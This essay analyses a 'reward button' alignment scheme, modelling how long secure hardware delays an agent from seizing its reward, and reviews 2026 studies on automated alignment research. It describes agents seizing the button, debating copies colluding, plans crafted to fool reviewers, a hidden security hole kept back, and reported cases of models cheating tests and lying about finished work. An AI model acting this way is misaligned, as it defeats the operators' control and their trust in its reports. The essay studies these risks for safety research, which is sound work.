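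Defences might improve too. If the operator's security work doubles $K$ every $n$ months, the agent's odds double only every $mn/(n-m)$ months. With $m=4$ and $n=8$, they double every eight months, so every delay in the model becomes twice as long. If $n$ is also 4, the odds stop growing. The operator would have to keep up this pace indefinitely, including for the parts of the channel that depend on people, who don't become twice as hard to fool every few months.

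Some barriers may hold however capable the agent is. Having to guess a 256-bit number is close to such a barrier, but an agent that can't guess the number will look for another way to get its reward. The delay is therefore permanent only if every other route to the reward has a barrier like this too.

The delay could also end early and suddenly if the agent finds a flaw in the code that checks tokens, or an employee willing to help. The model assumes smooth progress, but break-ins often depend on a single unnoticed mistake, so the delay isn't guaranteed to last 40 months.

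Doubling times of a few months are realistic for some abilities. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete on their own. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of eight months three months earlier. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted, and AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend. For software engineering, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives METR's doubling time of about 4.2 months.

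None of these figures measures an agent's odds of seizing a button. An agent that can complete tasks twice as long might have ten times the odds, or the same odds if its only route is to bribe someone who won't take bribes. But the figures do show how quickly an estimate of the delay can change. If $m$ fell from 8 to 4.7, the estimated delay would fall from 27 months to 16.

### Useful before it can take the button

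The delay is useful only if the agent can do valuable work before it can seize the button. Noosphere89, the reader who discussed the billion-dollar offer with Byrnes, doubted that an agent able to earn that much would do such work before it could seize the button. Byrnes replied that his argument works equally well with a less ambitious task or a more secure button.

The model shows what each answer contributes. Let $O_u$ be the agent's odds against a plain button when it first becomes able to do the job, and let $O^*$ be the odds at which it would try. The window between usefulness and seizure is then

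$$W=m\log_2\frac{O^*}{O_u}+m\log_2 K$$

A smaller task lowers $O_u$, and a more secure button raises $K$. Suppose the agent tries to seize the button at odds of 1 to 5 (about 17%) and $m$ is 4. Suppose also that an agent able to earn $1 billion would have even odds of seizing a plain button, and one just able to write a successful app would have odds of 1 to 1,000. These odds are guesses, chosen to show the pattern.

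| Task | Window with a plain button | With $K=10$ | With $K=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn $1 billion | None | 4 months | 31 months |
| Write a successful app | 31 months | 44 months | 70 months |

With $K=10$, the agent would be ready to seize the button long before the year of checks ended and it earned its first press. The offer makes sense only if the hardware is very good or the task requires far less ability than seizing the button.

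The kind of task probably matters as well as its size. An agent that runs a business has to handle money, hire people and persuade them, all of which would help it seize the button. Improving the design of a solar cell, another of Byrnes's examples, involves less of that kind of work. But Byrnes has in mind an agent with a general understanding of the world, so a technical job would limit its opportunities to seize the button more than its ability to do so.

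Noosphere89 conceded that a security failure could be dangerous. They also care about the delay because they expect AIs to do most of the work that matters for alignment, and doubt that regulation or trusted alignment techniques will arrive in time to make those AIs safe. If so, people will have to get good alignment research out of AIs they can't trust.

### Asking the agent for a better alignment method

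The operator could promise to press the button in return for a method of alignment that would still work after the hardware failed. The hardware would then need to stay secure only until the operator could build a safer agent. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes says this isn't a completely crazy idea, but he expects it to fail in one of two ways. The agent may find it easier to seize the button than to solve the problem, or it may produce a plan that convinces the operator but doesn't work.

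Better hardware helps with the danger that the agent seizes the button. Byrnes thinks that solving alignment and explaining the solution to a person is harder than subverting the setup, for example by talking someone into connecting the agent to the internet. He may be right about a plain button, but in the model, better hardware can let the agent solve alignment before it can seize the button. If the agent would learn to solve alignment two years after it could seize a plain button, a $K$ above 64 would delay the seizure long enough. But nobody knows how long that gap would be, and people would also need time to check the method and build something with it.

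Secure reward hardware doesn't stop an AI from proposing a convincing plan that doesn't work. Noosphere89 considers this danger manageable because in many fields it is much easier to check a solution than to find one. On this view, researchers can have good taste in ideas only because they can recognise good ideas they couldn't have produced. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives examples of this gap. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Writing the code for a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

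These examples leave out that the operator can refuse to press the button for any plan they don't understand and ask for a simpler one. The operator needs to recognise only one good plan, not judge every plan the agent might write.

Byrnes sides with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who thinks checking is often hard. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth contrasts his view with the one he attributes to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, that checking is generally easy. Wentworth writes that delegation is "fundamentally viable" if Christiano is right. Otherwise, people who delegate will get the qualities they know how to check for, which may not include the ones that keep them alive. Refusing every plan they can't check wouldn't help if no plan they can check is good enough.

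Byrnes's own argument is that the agent gets the button pressed for convincing the operator that a plan works, whether or not it does. He cites Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that powerful AI will probably kill everyone, as an example of how far experts disagree about alignment plans. If a correct argument about alignment were easy to recognise, that disagreement should have been settled by now.

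Suppose reviewers wrongly accept 10% of unsound plans. A careless but honest researcher who sends them one unsound plan has a 10% chance of getting it accepted. If an agent drafts 20 such plans, there is an 88% chance that the reviewers would accept at least one, assuming they judge each independently. If the agent can predict their reactions, it will send only a plan they would accept. To keep the agent's chance of success below 10%, the reviewers would have to accept no more than about one unsound plan in 200. So people can be good at checking ordinary research and still do badly against an agent that chooses what to show them.

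Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that something similar could happen with agents that have no hidden plan. Training on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Some mistakes may also be of a kind that human researchers rarely make, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

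They also worry about how people combine results. Ten papers that each give some reason to think the next AI is safe might look overwhelming together, but they could all be wrong if they rely on the same wrong theory of how AI models behave. In most sciences later experiments expose such errors, but in alignment the decisive experiment may be the release of a dangerous AI. The year's wait therefore does much less for an alignment plan than for a business, because the plan's most important test can't happen unless somebody builds the more powerful AI during that year.

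Current models sometimes cheat or lie when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. An agent asked for an alignment method beyond its ability would be in much the same position, except that the operator would have no quick test to expose the cheating or lying.

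Mathematical work has this problem too, although proofs should be relatively easy to check. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) describes AI agents that search for new algorithms and write arguments that the algorithms are correct. AI reviewers in several roles caught many bugs, but checking remained the main bottleneck. When an argument was wrong, the researchers often couldn't tell whether it was an honest mistake or an attempt to look correct.

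### Two debaters and their buttons

Byrnes's idea of a debate between two copies of the agent might make it easier for the operator to check the alignment plan. The copy that criticises the plan has a reason to point out flaws the operator would have missed, and the operator only has to follow the argument about them.

His objection, that the copies would cooperate to take over the buttons, also applies to an AI judge, because it would have the same interest.

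The earlier thresholds suggest that debate could even make a joint attempt more likely. Two equally good debaters each win about half the time, which makes honest work less attractive and lowers the patient agent's threshold for an immediate attempt from 19% to 10%.

The operator could try to divide the debaters by offering either of them extra presses for reporting a plot. In the same example, a seizure sure to succeed was worth 476 immediate presses and continued cooperation was worth 45.5. A plot with a 30% chance of success is worth about 143, so an informer would want a bonus of about 97 presses to make up the difference. The operator can easily provide them, because a press takes almost no effort. But generous bonuses give the debaters a reason to stage plots and take turns reporting them. Two copies of one agent are also likely to reason alike, which would make it easier for each to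 predict whether the other will inform.

Byrnes's objection therefore isn't conclusive, since plotters need to trust each other and an operator can make that harder. But nobody has shown that a bonus would stop two very capable copies from plotting together, and the operator would be relying on it when a mistake could be fatal.

Debate also has trouble with alignment questions when the debaters are honest rivals. The usual approach is to break a hard question into parts that a judge can settle. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some parts will still need difficult judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a more powerful one. Existing methods also lack a good way to combine uncertain answers that may share an error.

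### What automated researchers can do so far

The strongest recent evidence for Noosphere89's side is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, AI agents tried to fix ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, wrote training methods, and tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip.

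A separate program scored each method on three to five benchmarks per fault. For each benchmark, it calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that made no progress on even one benchmark scored zero overall. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. One more benchmark per fault was hidden from the agents to test whether the improvement was real.

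For every fault, the top method also improved the score on the hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the results didn't generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark, so the checking worked partly because the researchers had measured each fault in several ways.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so partly reflects luck.

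An early experiment came closer to the plan of using one AI to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the unfinished model scored 65% on a test of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. Ten cases involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer, with some overlap. The study reported none of these methods among its results. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor found, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that cared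 only about getting its reward button pressed might try much harder.

The study shows that people can delegate alignment work when they have good measures of success. An operator could press the button for a high score on a hidden benchmark without having to trust the agent's explanation. But the most important fault in the reward-button case, that the agent will seize the button when it can, is harder to measure. An agent that has this fault and knows it can't seize the button yet has every reason to pass the same tests as an agent without it. An alignment method could therefore score very well on every benchmark and leave the fault in place.

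Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on work that has no such measure. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own use of the model and further money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

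The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, abandoned them after weak tests on small datasets, and presented the failures as findings. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in similar ways.

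These results give both sides of the dispute some support. Kirgis and colleagues recognised poor research without much difficulty, as Noosphere89 would expect. The agents' own reviews also never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the same faults. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether those reviews would have recognised a good one.

The human graders had also spent months on the question they were judging. Nobody could grade a new solution to alignment from that position, since nobody has solved alignment. The agents weren't trying to fool anyone, and they dropped their more impressive claims when the evidence went against them, whereas Byrnes is worried about work that looks much better than it is. The study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them, so it is better evidence about the limits of mid-2026 agents than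 about how well people can check a stronger agent's work.

*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) found a similar weakness by comparing AI research ideas with the choices made in human papers. Agreement scores averaged 0.15 across all ideas and 0.29 for the best idea per paper. The agents were better at finding the same broad problem than at choosing the same way to study it. A different choice isn't necessarily worse, so these scores are weaker evidence of quality than the authors' rejections.

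An operator might use other AIs to check the plan. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) tested how well models can do this kind of checking, using 1,858 pairs of proposed experiments. One proposal in each pair came from a published paper, and the other was a copy with a small edit that introduced a flaw. To succeed on a pair, a model had to pick the sounder proposal twice, with the order reversed the second time, so random guessing would succeed on about a quarter of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9%. Some of its failures may be due to flawed test pairs, because human reviewers judged only about 86% of a sample to be valid.

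The kind of mistake matters more here than the number of mistakes. Models tended to prefer a flawed design if it looked more specific, transparent or conventional, and an agent that wanted the button pressed could easily give a bad plan all three qualities. Researchers also created the flaws in these pairs by making minimal edits, so the test did not include an agent searching for flaws the checker would miss.

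Together, the studies favor Noosphere89's view on problems with several good measures and Byrnes's view on judging a whole alignment plan. They also suggest that agents like those tested in mid-2026 couldn't yet produce such a plan. If an agent must become much more capable before it can, it will also be more likely to seize the button by then.

### Whether the time is worth its cost

Delay can do harm if people rely on the agent more while they wait. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes expects demonstrations to become more impressive and profits to grow for quite a while, even if nobody makes progress on shaping the agents' goals. Suppose the money, staff and computer systems under the agent's control double every year. They would grow about tenfold over the 40 months of delay that the hardware provides when $K$ is 1,000, so a seizure at the end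 of that period would be much worse than one at the start.

Those resources would also help the agent prepare. If they shortened the doubling time of its odds from four months to three, the 40 months would shrink to 30. The operator would find it harder to switch the agent off, because each month without trouble would increase the loss from doing so, and no visible fault would justify that loss.

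Alignment research may not keep pace with AI capabilities during the delay. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took half an hour to train and the tests were quick. They warn that harder faults may appear only when an AI works by itself for days, so each experiment would take much longer. Improvements in ability are often easier to measure than improvements in alignment. Extra months could therefore widen the gap between what agents can do and what people know about making them safe.

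Better hardware might also remove a useful warning. A weak agent that tried and failed to seize a badly guarded button would reveal its goal to its operator while it could do little harm. An operator could get some of this warning by giving an early version of the agent a poorly protected button in an isolated test. The test would become less reliable as agents got better at recognising when they were being tested.

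The safest uses of the delay don't depend on the agent's honesty. People could continue their own research on reward functions or build tests for faults that nobody can yet measure. They could also reward the agent for results they can check without trusting it, such as proofs that a simple program can verify, though a person would still have to decide whether each proof was of the right theorem.

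An operator who asks the agent to find holes in the button's own security can try out each reported hole to see whether it works, but no test shows that the agent has reported them all. An agent that finds 20 holes could report 19, collect 19 presses, and keep the last hole for itself.
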